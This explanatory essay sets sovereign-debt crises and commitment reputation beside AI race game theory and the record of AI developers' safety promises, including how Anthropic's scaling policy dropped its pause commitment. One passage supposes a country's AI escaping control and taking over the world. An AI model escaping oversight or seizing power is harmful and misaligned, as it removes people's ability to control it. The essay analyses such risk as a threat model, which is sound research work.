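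### Standoffs over the US debt ceiling

US law limits how much the federal government can borrow, but Congress sets the government's spending and taxes separately. If Congress does not raise the limit in time, the Treasury runs out of money to pay its bills. Almost everyone in Congress wants to avoid this, but each party wants the other to make concessions to get the limit raised. Because the deadline is fairly well known, neither side loses much by waiting until the last few days.

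In 1979 the Treasury accidentally paid about $120 million of maturing bills late. Congress had raised the debt limit in early April, just before the Treasury would have run out of money, but the equipment that prepared the checks failed. The finance scholars Terry Zivney and Richard Marcus later estimated that interest rates on Treasury bills rose by about 0.6 percentage points. Other events were also moving interest rates that spring, so the late payments may have had a smaller effect.

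The 2011 standoff had a different unwanted result. President Obama signed a deal on August 2, the day the Treasury had expected to exhaust its borrowing authority. Three days later, Standard & Poor's lowered the US credit rating for the first time. Congress's auditors estimated that the delay raised the government's borrowing costs by $1.3 billion that year. The deal also set up a committee to find savings, with automatic cuts to defense and domestic programs if it failed. Negotiators made the cuts unattractive to both parties to force the committee to agree, but it did not, and the cuts began in March 2013.

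Congress has changed the debt limit roughly 80 times since 1960, and only the 1979 episode ended in late payments. Most of those changes involved no serious standoff, so the risk during one is probably higher than one in 80. A forecaster should estimate the chance of an accidental default separately from the chance that politicians choose to default.

### The 2026 race experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple technology race. The study recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps.

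Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

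Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk | Players analyzed | Share of Unsafe choices, from round 2 | Average points each if both always choose Unsafe |
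|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 6.8 |

Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each on average. At the two higher risk levels, pairs would therefore have done much better if both had always chosen Safe, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more cautious at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe more often at 10 percent, but the researchers added that version later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent level. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and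 other characteristics.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. Among players in an even race who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of analysis planned in advance, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26 percent in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by 21 percent in the other (p = 0.113). Only the first result was statistically significant, and only barely. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns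 after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The payoffs make it hard to call these choices gambling for recovery. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn 5.4 points on average, less than an Unsafe player at any of the three risk levels. Choosing Unsafe could therefore be ordinary self-interest. At the 90 percent risk level, a player could do better still by choosing Safe once and Unsafe afterward. This player would finish half a step behind, avoid any setback and keep about 16.6 points.

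The race was also short, had only two players and paid a few pounds at most. Nobody outside the race could be hurt, unlike in a real AI accident. Every version of the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one.

### AI developers that fall behind

The theory predicts that a frontier AI developer will take more risk than the average payoff justifies when it has fallen behind, or when it leads but expects a rival to overtake it. This should happen mainly when careful progress would not secure something vital to the person in charge, such as new funding or their job, but a risky release might.

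Suppose a struggling developer could sell itself to a rival for $5 billion. If it rushes out a model instead, it has a 10 percent chance of being worth $30 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Rushing is worth $3 billion on average, so it is economically dominated, but a chief executive who would lose the job in a sale might still prefer it. If the chance of success were 20 percent, rushing would be worth $6 billion on average, and the owners would want it too out of ordinary self-interest, even if a failure would badly hurt people outside the company.

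A developer far behind may have less reason to gamble than one close to the lead, since a single risky release would not let it catch up. In a 2012 study of professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt, the economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found that risk-taking rose and then fell as athletes ranked further behind the leader.

Some evidence from real developers fits the prediction. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, under pressure to keep its lead, had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. That July, xAI, a relative latecomer, released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report, which it published about six weeks later. Also in July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave its three best safety grades to Anthropic, OpenAI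 and Google DeepMind, and lower grades to xAI, Meta and two Chinese developers.

These grades are a poor test, however, because leading companies may have more money for safety work, and Anthropic's founders cared about safety long before the company was among the leaders. A better test would be whether the same company takes more risks after losing ground.

Meta is a partial counterexample. After a disappointing model release in April 2025, it spent billions of dollars on researchers and a stake in the data company Scale AI. But that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it made freely available. A company that falls behind can take large financial risks without lowering its safety standards, at least if it has as much money as Meta.

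The calls for a slower pace in September 2026 also count somewhat against the prediction, since they came from close competitors. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. A call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of restraint, particularly from a company that is behind and would gain time to catch up. Postponing a stock offering is better evidence because it could cost OpenAI money, though business reasons may also have contributed to the decision.

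The developers' position resembles a war of attrition, since each would prefer a slower pace but none wants to slow down alone. In Alesina and Drazen's model, though, the standoff ends as soon as one side gives in. If only Anthropic slowed down, its rivals could continue and the public would still face most of the danger, so Anthropic would gain less by going first than a side in the model gains by giving in.

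Smaller concessions are easier to make. ABC News reports that Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's without waiting for other companies to do the same, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Neither promise required the company to hold back a model. In November 2026, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next frontier model, which was probably a larger concession.

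## Beliefs about what rivals and creditors will do

In Conesa and Kehoe's model, a panic among lenders can make a government default on debt it would otherwise have repaid. A lender who expects the others to stop lending has good reason to stop too, and together they cause the default they feared. This is called a self-fulfilling crisis. Similarly, two countries that would both prefer to develop AI slowly may end up racing because each expects the other to race.

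### How lenders can cause a default

Lenders who expect a government to default can cause the default by charging higher interest, as Calvo showed in *Servicing the Public Debt* (1988). Suppose a government needs to borrow 100 for a year and the safe interest rate is zero. It has an 80 percent chance of having 150 next year and a 20 percent chance of having 110, and lenders get nothing if it can't pay in full. Lenders who expect full repayment charge no interest, and the government can repay the 100 even if it has only 110. Lenders who expect a default in the bad case require a promised repayment of 125, because an 80 percent chance of 125 is worth 100. A government with 110 can't pay 125, so it defaults in the bad case, as they expected.

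The economy is the same in both cases, and only the lenders' expectations differ. Calvo suggested capping interest rates as one possible remedy. If this government refused to pay more than 10 percent, it would owe at most 110 and could always repay. The problem also disappears if the bad case is mild enough. A government sure of having at least 125 could repay even at the rate pessimistic lenders demand.

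Lenders may also refuse to lend at any interest rate. *A Self-Fulfilling Model of Mexico's 1994-95 Debt Crisis* (Cole and Kehoe, 1996) describes a "crisis zone", a range of debt in which the government prefers to repay if it can sell new bonds and to default if it can't. Suppose all of a country's debt is due this year, and defaulting would hurt the country as much as paying 20 at once. With new loans, it can spread the payments over many years, which hurts only a fifth as much as paying everything at once. The crisis zone then runs from 20 to 100.

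| Debt due | If lenders keep lending | If lenders stop |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Repay | Repay |
| 20 to 100 (the crisis zone) | Repay | Default |
| Above 100 | Default | Default |

A single lender who held all the debt would keep lending to a government in the crisis zone, since that would get the debt repaid. But a small investor who lends while everyone else refuses only adds to their own losses.

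The crisis zone is smaller when debt falls due later. If only half of the debt were due this year, the government would repay debts of up to about 33, instead of 20, without new loans. Mexico's debt was mostly very short-term, and Kehoe and Cole concluded that its crisis zone included even the fairly low debt it had before the crisis. Mexico avoided default after the United States and the International Monetary Fund arranged a rescue of about $50 billion.

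In the pair's later paper, *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (2000), a government in the zone has reason to pay down its debt until it is safe, though perhaps slowly if the debt is high or a panic is unlikely. *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises, Revisited* describes panics that don't end in immediate default. In some, the government sharply cuts its borrowing, and in others it sells even more debt at low prices.

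Panic and justified fear are hard to tell apart because both raise interest rates. Bocola and Dovis (2019), in a paper also called *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, looked at how governments respond. In their model, a government that fears a panic sells longer-term bonds so that less debt falls due at once. A government whose economy is simply weak sells shorter-term bonds, which lenders accept at lower interest. Italy's debt became shorter-term during the crisis of 2008 to 2012. After adjusting for changes in the price of long-term borrowing, Bocola and Dovis attributed only 13 percent of Italy's extra interest costs to the risk of a panic.

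That estimate does not cover Calvo's mechanism, in which lenders keep lending but charge too much interest. *Self Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* finds that this mechanism can matter a good deal, especially when an economy has stagnated. Beliefs may therefore have mattered more in Italy than the 13 percent suggests, but Italy also had a deep recession and weak public finances. A sudden jump in interest rates may reflect problems like these as well as panic.

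### Making default more expensive

A government that would suffer badly from default can ignore more panics. Niermann (2025), in *Can bond vigilantes be reassured by a higher economic cost of default?*, studied 23 US court rulings in creditors' lawsuits against Argentina. A ruling in creditors' favor makes default more painful for any government that borrows under the same law, so Niermann looked at how the rulings affected the dollar bonds of Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Peru. When a ruling raised by 1 percent the share of their money that creditors expected to recover after a default, the estimated probability of a default in the next year fell by 0.46 percent.

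This is decent evidence that a higher cost of default makes investors expect fewer defaults, because Argentina's court cases had little to do with Peru's economy. However, Niermann estimated both the recovery rate and the probability of default from the same bond prices, so an error in one could affect the other. The conclusion that the rulings prevented panics comes from Niermann's model, which extends Cole and Kehoe's, rather than directly from the evidence.

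In the example above, raising the cost of default from 20 to 30 would take a government that owes 25 out of the crisis zone, because it would now repay even if lenders stopped lending. But if a collapse in export prices forced it to default anyway, the country would lose 30 instead of 20. The same drawback appears in Niermann's model, which also suggests that a short-sighted government hit by repeated slumps will keep borrowing from its harshest creditors until it has both a large debt and a very high cost of default.

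### A race between two countries

In a hypothetical game, two countries each choose whether to race toward advanced AI or go slowly. A country that races alone gets 10, and the other gets 0. If both race or both go slowly, each gets 4. A catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by L, whoever caused it. Its probability is 2 percent if neither races, 5 percent if one does and 6 percent if both do.

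| Average result for one country | L = 100 | L = 300 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| It races alone | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Its rival races alone | −5 | −15 | −25 |
| Both race | −2 | −14 | −26 |
| Best reply to a slow rival | Race | Go slowly | Go slowly |
| Best reply to a racing rival | Race | Race | Go slowly |

Racing against a slow rival improves the prize by 6 and adds 3 percentage points of risk, so racing is worthwhile if L is below 200. If the rival is also racing, the prize improves by 4 and the risk rises by only 1 point, so racing is worthwhile if L is below 400.

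Below 200, each country therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 200 and 400, each country does what it expects the other to do. Both going slowly and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither country would change its choice alone. Above 400, racing is strictly dominated, because going slowly has a better average result whatever the rival does.

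The total risk does not affect these choices. If every probability were 20 percentage points higher, the thresholds would still be 200 and 400, because a country can avoid only the risk that its own racing adds.

Between the thresholds, a forecaster needs to know how likely each country thinks the other is to race. At L = 300, a country gains 1 by racing if its rival races and loses 3 if its rival goes slowly, so it should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to race. The cutoff is 50 percent at L = 250 and 90 percent at L = 350.

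The two countries may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. If one thinks L is 150 and the other thinks 300, the first races whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it expects the first to race. Convincing only one government of the danger may therefore not slow the race.

At L = 500, two countries that care only about these results won't race. But suppose racing also earns each country's leaders a political bonus worth 2, perhaps because it pleases the groups they depend on. Against a racing rival, a leader now gets −24 by racing and −25 by going slowly. Against a slow rival, the leader gets −13 by racing and −6 by going slowly. Each side therefore does best by copying the other again.

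Both countries can now end up with −26 when they could have had −6, although racing is still strictly dominated for each nation. This outcome requires both the bonus and fear that the rival will race. Leaders who trusted each other would go slowly despite the bonus, and without the bonus, going slowly is the better reply even to a racing rival. If only one country's leaders had the bonus, they would have no reason to race once they understood that the other side would not. When both sides have the bonus, a leader races only if they think the chance that the rival will race is more than 7 in 8.

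### Whether a second racer adds danger

The country in this game can be better off staying out of a race because a second racer raises the risk from 5 to 6 percent. Several published models assume that a second racer adds no risk.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the US research organization RAND, presents one such model. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Exactly one of them develops AGI first. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount.

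For example, suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. A country has a 50 percent chance of being first if both make the same choice, but only 30 percent if it holds back while the other accelerates. Accelerating raises its chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16. If the shared cost of acceleration is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is higher, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. But even at a cost of 1,000, the best reply to acceleration is to accelerate, because the rival has already imposed the full cost on both.

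Abraham and colleagues also considered a race that lasts many rounds. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so that a country that accelerates alone gains a net 6 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as a restrained country earns at least 0.67 more per round from ordinary AI products than an accelerating one. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn at least 6 more per round. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when AGI seems close, provided the prize outweighs the danger.

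*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, reaches a similar result with a different calculation. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once a builder's chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so once a rival is certain to build, building too adds no risk. Its author acknowledges in a reply to a comment that if the loser's AI were also dangerous, restraint could be the only equilibrium.

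For the same reason, the cost of disaster does not affect the decision in Tan's race. Suppose deploying an AI costs 1, the AI is 90 percent likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each side 50. Counting the disaster, deployment is worthwhile only if a safe AI is worth more than about 6.7. But a player who expects the rival to deploy if they hold back will deploy if a safe AI is worth more than about 1.1. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If a disaster costs 500, the upper figure rises to about 57 and the lower one does not change.

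Tan also shows how good intentions can make matters worse. Suppose the player in this example thinks its own AI is 90 percent likely to be safe but its rival's is only 88 percent likely. With a disaster cost of 50, that difference is worth 1, which covers the cost of deployment. The player would now deploy even an AI worth nothing to stop the rival from deploying first. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as executives who have justified competing partly by claiming better safety or values, though they can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

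Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. The comparison therefore fits the last stage of a race better than the decision to start one. As remedies, Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the harm, or sharing the prize. If the loser received half of the AI's value, nobody would have a reason to be first.

The assumption about a second racer probably fits some dangers better than others. If one country's AI escaped and took over the world, it might not matter much that another country was also racing. But when two countries race, terrorists have two chances to steal a dangerous model, and each country gives the other less time to test.

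### How many rivals, and how much they know

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team trades safety for speed, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. The probability that the AI is safe equals that team's safety level. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward the winner, which runs from 0 to 1. If the AI is unsafe, everyone gets 0.

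When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the AI is 30 percent likely to be safe if the teams are complete enemies (an enmity of 1) and 60 percent likely if enmity is 0.5. If the leader were more careful, the other team would cut its own safety and overtake. Two equally capable teams take no precautions, however slight their enmity. They would take some if they didn't know they were equal, so more information can make the race more dangerous.

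The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to a complete enemy, and gives both a payoff of 0. This makes recklessness more attractive in the model than it would be to a government that feared extinction more than defeat.

More competitors usually raise the risk in this model, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When an industry's resources are split among more firms, more of them go into speed. Above a certain number of firms, each one races even though reaching AGI is a losing bet on average. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hurt firms that had stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

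Giving each firm more computing power always speeds up AGI, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on which side of the cutoff the industry is on. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms use some of those resources for safety. A firm that can convincingly commit to a slower pace also gives its rivals reason to slow down.

Polborn's *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) finds a different effect of the number of firms. In its model, a race becomes dangerous with just two competitors, and adding more makes it less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines how much risk everyone can end up taking. This resembles the example in which one country thinks L is 150, and it suggests that forecasters should pay more attention to the least worried developer than to the average one.

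*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. As in the two-country game, low risk leads to racing, moderate risk allows either racing or restraint, and high risk rules out a permanent race. The leading firm can lower the risk by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. If the danger is great enough, pausing is worthwhile even if the rival never slows down.

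The cutoffs depend on how fast safety research moves. In one example, safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Racing is then possible and restraint isn't if the risk of disaster, averaged in a particular way over the race, is below 0.5 per unit of time. Racing can't last if the risk is above 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of the maximum speed, these cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

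Restraint is also harder if firms can hide their progress. When a firm keeps its new models secret until release, it can build up a lead before its rival notices. At middling levels of risk, restraint survives only if this delay is short. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the threat of that response keeps both slow. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach a seemingly contradictory result about information because their teams choose only once and so can't respond to each other.

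In this model, high risk does not guarantee that firms will slow down. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, a pause would leave firms exposed to danger for a long time, and the leader may prefer to keep racing. A slowdown that would have been stable early on may therefore be impossible later.

### Is racing really dominated?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for one. Their model has outcomes like the three in the two-country game, plus a fourth, in which the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up. In the model, states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and least likely when they greatly fear losing control of the AI or doubt that anyone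 can build superintelligence.

The result depends heavily on how much risk racing adds. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause is completely safe and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They base the figure partly on a survey in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. But the survey covered advanced AI in general, so some of that risk might remain without a race. In the two-country game, increasing the risk added by racing from 3 to 15 percentage points would lower the first threshold from 200 to 40.

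People who favor racing often believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a country about to lose the race has reason to attack before its rival finishes, and that racing becomes more dangerous as the expected advantage grows. They call this a "trust dilemma", in which each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would too, and they consider cooperation achievable.

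*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state in its model tries to maximize its capability relative to its rival's. The states give no weight to the harm from a catastrophe, so the risk of one could not deter them, however large the harm. Some governments may think this way, but the model is not evidence that they do, because this is one of its assumptions.

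Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a stronger case for racing. In a 2024 passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he calls a safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful". He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. If he is right, a higher L in the two-country game would come with a bigger prize, and the thresholds would rise too.

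Two common arguments for racing raise different thresholds. If a hostile winner would make being left behind worth −10 instead of 0, the second threshold rises from 400 to 1,400, while the first stays at 200. Fear of a hostile winner is therefore a reason to race only if the rival is racing too. If a decisive lead makes winning alone worth 30 instead of 10, the first threshold rises from 200 to about 867. With both changes, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, as long as L is below about 867.

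Whether a lead would be decisive is uncertain. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some simulations the follower caught up, and in others a modest early lead grew until the follower could no longer compete. An advantage could become permanent even without AI that rapidly improved itself, if profits from using AI paid for more hardware. But Sytsma assumed that AGI would be reliable and under control, so the simulations did not test whether the lead would be worth the risk.

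Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that even a large lead would let the United States impose its will on China. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States fought those wars with limited aims and without anything like superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who expect spies to erode any lead quickly.

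The claim that racing is strictly dominated looks too strong. It holds only if a second racer adds noticeable risk and leaders consider a catastrophe many times worse than losing. The claim that a state must race whatever its rival does is also weak, because it holds only if the catastrophe is modest or the prize is very large. For leaders who take extinction seriously, the middle case, in which each side copies the other, is probably the most realistic, though those leaders may disagree about how much risk racing adds.

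In that case, much depends on what China intends. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mateusz reads the evidence similarly and notes that the US commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 cited no evidence for its claims about China's aims. But Chinese secrecy makes both judgments uncertain, and companies such as Alibaba have announced plans to build superintelligence.

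At L = 300, racing would be the better choice for the United States only if it thought the chance that China would race was above 75 percent. An American crash program could itself raise the chance above that level. If it did, later evidence that China was racing would not show that the original fear had been correct.

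## How AI safety commitments are kept, softened and dropped

If two rivals race only because each expects the other to, a promise of restraint could keep both from racing, provided both believe it. AI companies have published many such promises, but outsiders can enforce few of them. Lenders similarly have little power to make governments repay their debts, yet governments repay most of what they borrow.

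### Why governments keep promises to lenders

Michael Tomz studied three centuries of lending to governments in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) and argued that investors sort governments into three types. A "stalwart" pays in good times and bad, a "fair-weather" government pays in good times and defaults in bad ones, and a "lemon" may default even when it could easily pay. Investors cannot see a government's type, so they charge new borrowers extra and watch whether they repay. They learn much more from a payment made during a depression than from one made during a boom, when stalwarts and fair-weather governments both pay.

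Argentina kept paying its foreign bonds through the 1930s, while most of Latin America defaulted. Britain bought much of Argentina's beef and could have retaliated against a default by cutting that trade. But Argentina also paid its American bondholders, whose government had much less trade to threaten. Tomz concludes that Argentina was protecting its reputation.

Forecasters can apply the same reasoning to AI companies. Suppose a forecaster thinks a developer is equally likely to be a stalwart or a fair-weather promise-keeper. If keeping a promise requires almost no sacrifice, a stalwart might keep it 95 percent of the time and a fair-weather developer 90 percent. Seeing the developer keep it then raises the chance that it is a stalwart only from 50 to 51 percent. If the developer could lose its market lead by keeping the promise, the figures might be 60 and 15 percent, and seeing it keep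 the promise raises the chance to 80 percent.

Reputation doesn't explain why some governments refuse to pay debts they could afford and suffer little for it. The legal scholar Odette Lienau, whose reading of the Soviet default Gill follows, argues in *Rethinking Sovereign Debt* (2014) that people have disagreed about who owes these debts. If a debt belongs to the state, a new government inherits it. If it belongs to the ruler who spent the money, a new government can refuse to pay without thinking it has broken a promise. In 1922 Costa Rica voided the contracts of Federico Tinoco, a dictator who had fled three years earlier. US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, acting as arbitrator, rejected a Canadian bank's claim because the bank had known its money was for Tinoco's personal use. Costa Rica could still sell bonds in New York in 1926.

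Many officials also simply believe that agreements must be kept, a norm lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda*. The effect of this belief is hard to measure because a minister who holds it usually acts the same way as one who fears for the country's credit.

Governments that can't or won't pay their debts in full usually renegotiate them. *Sovereign Haircuts* counts 327 restructurings since 1815, and outright repudiations such as Soviet Russia's are rare by comparison. A forecaster who asks only whether a promise will be kept or abandoned will therefore miss the most common kind of failure, in which the debtor keeps part of the promise and renegotiates the rest.

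### Promises without a creditor

Unlike a bond, an AI safety commitment usually has no contract, payment date, or market price that falls when investors lose trust. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them if they publish their reasons, much as a government can rewrite the law that governs its own bonds.

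Reputation can still work through employees and customers. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies whose offers they declined which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

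The best compliance data concern eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company can protect its weights well without disclosing how, so these scores probably understate compliance. They also show that the public often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

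Some promises lapse without an announcement. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling AI systems smarter than people. The two leaders of the team doing this work left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. The lapse fits Lienau's point about new governments, since the people who had most wanted the promise were no longer there to defend it.

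Other companies write exceptions into their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

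The revision also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tests for under the framework. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni called this a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues" (Fortune, 2025). Another researcher told Fortune that persuasion is hard to test before release and that OpenAI could reasonably deal with it through its terms of service.

The exception for rivals makes sense if a rival's release has already created most of the danger. But nearly every developer can point to a less careful one, and if they all adopt the exception, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone.

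### How Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

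The company changed the policy four times in the next two and a half years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a record of the changes. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how an escape clause grew alongside them. (Both work at GovAI, a research organization, but wrote in their own names.)

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes the pause commitment, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
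| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones; the longest gap between full tests doubles to six months |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds new thresholds but drops a promise to define the tests for each level one level in advance |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders; Anthropic activates ASL-3 the same month |
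| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the pause commitment |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. In May 2025, for example, it argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by insiders would add little to it. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement was falling due, when it was convenient for the company to find the requirement unnecessary.

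Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The stronger measures, including security good enough to stop government hackers, are now only recommendations for the industry. The old policy would have required that security of Anthropic at a level above ASL-3.

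Anthropic also dropped one of its thresholds for AI that does AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The remaining threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most dangerous internal ones and explaining why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are creating similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects much of the board, must approve the report. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it says are not hard commitments. Outsiders must review a Risk Report only if it covers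 an extremely capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
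| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These terms resemble the middle case of the two-country game, in which each side does what it expects the other to do. But Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when the old commitment would have put it at the greatest disadvantage. It also does not promise to delay if the evidence about its rivals is unclear, as it often will be when companies keep unreleased models secret.

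### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it could not tell clearly whether models had crossed its danger thresholds. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so other companies were unlikely to face the same requirements. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest security standard "currently not possible".

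The uncertainty about tests is a weak reason to drop a pause, since Anthropic had handled it before by adding the safeguards as a precaution. Its point about impossible safeguards is more serious. But a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready is easy to keep until the safeguards prove hard to build, and Anthropic withdrew the promise when it began to look hard to keep.

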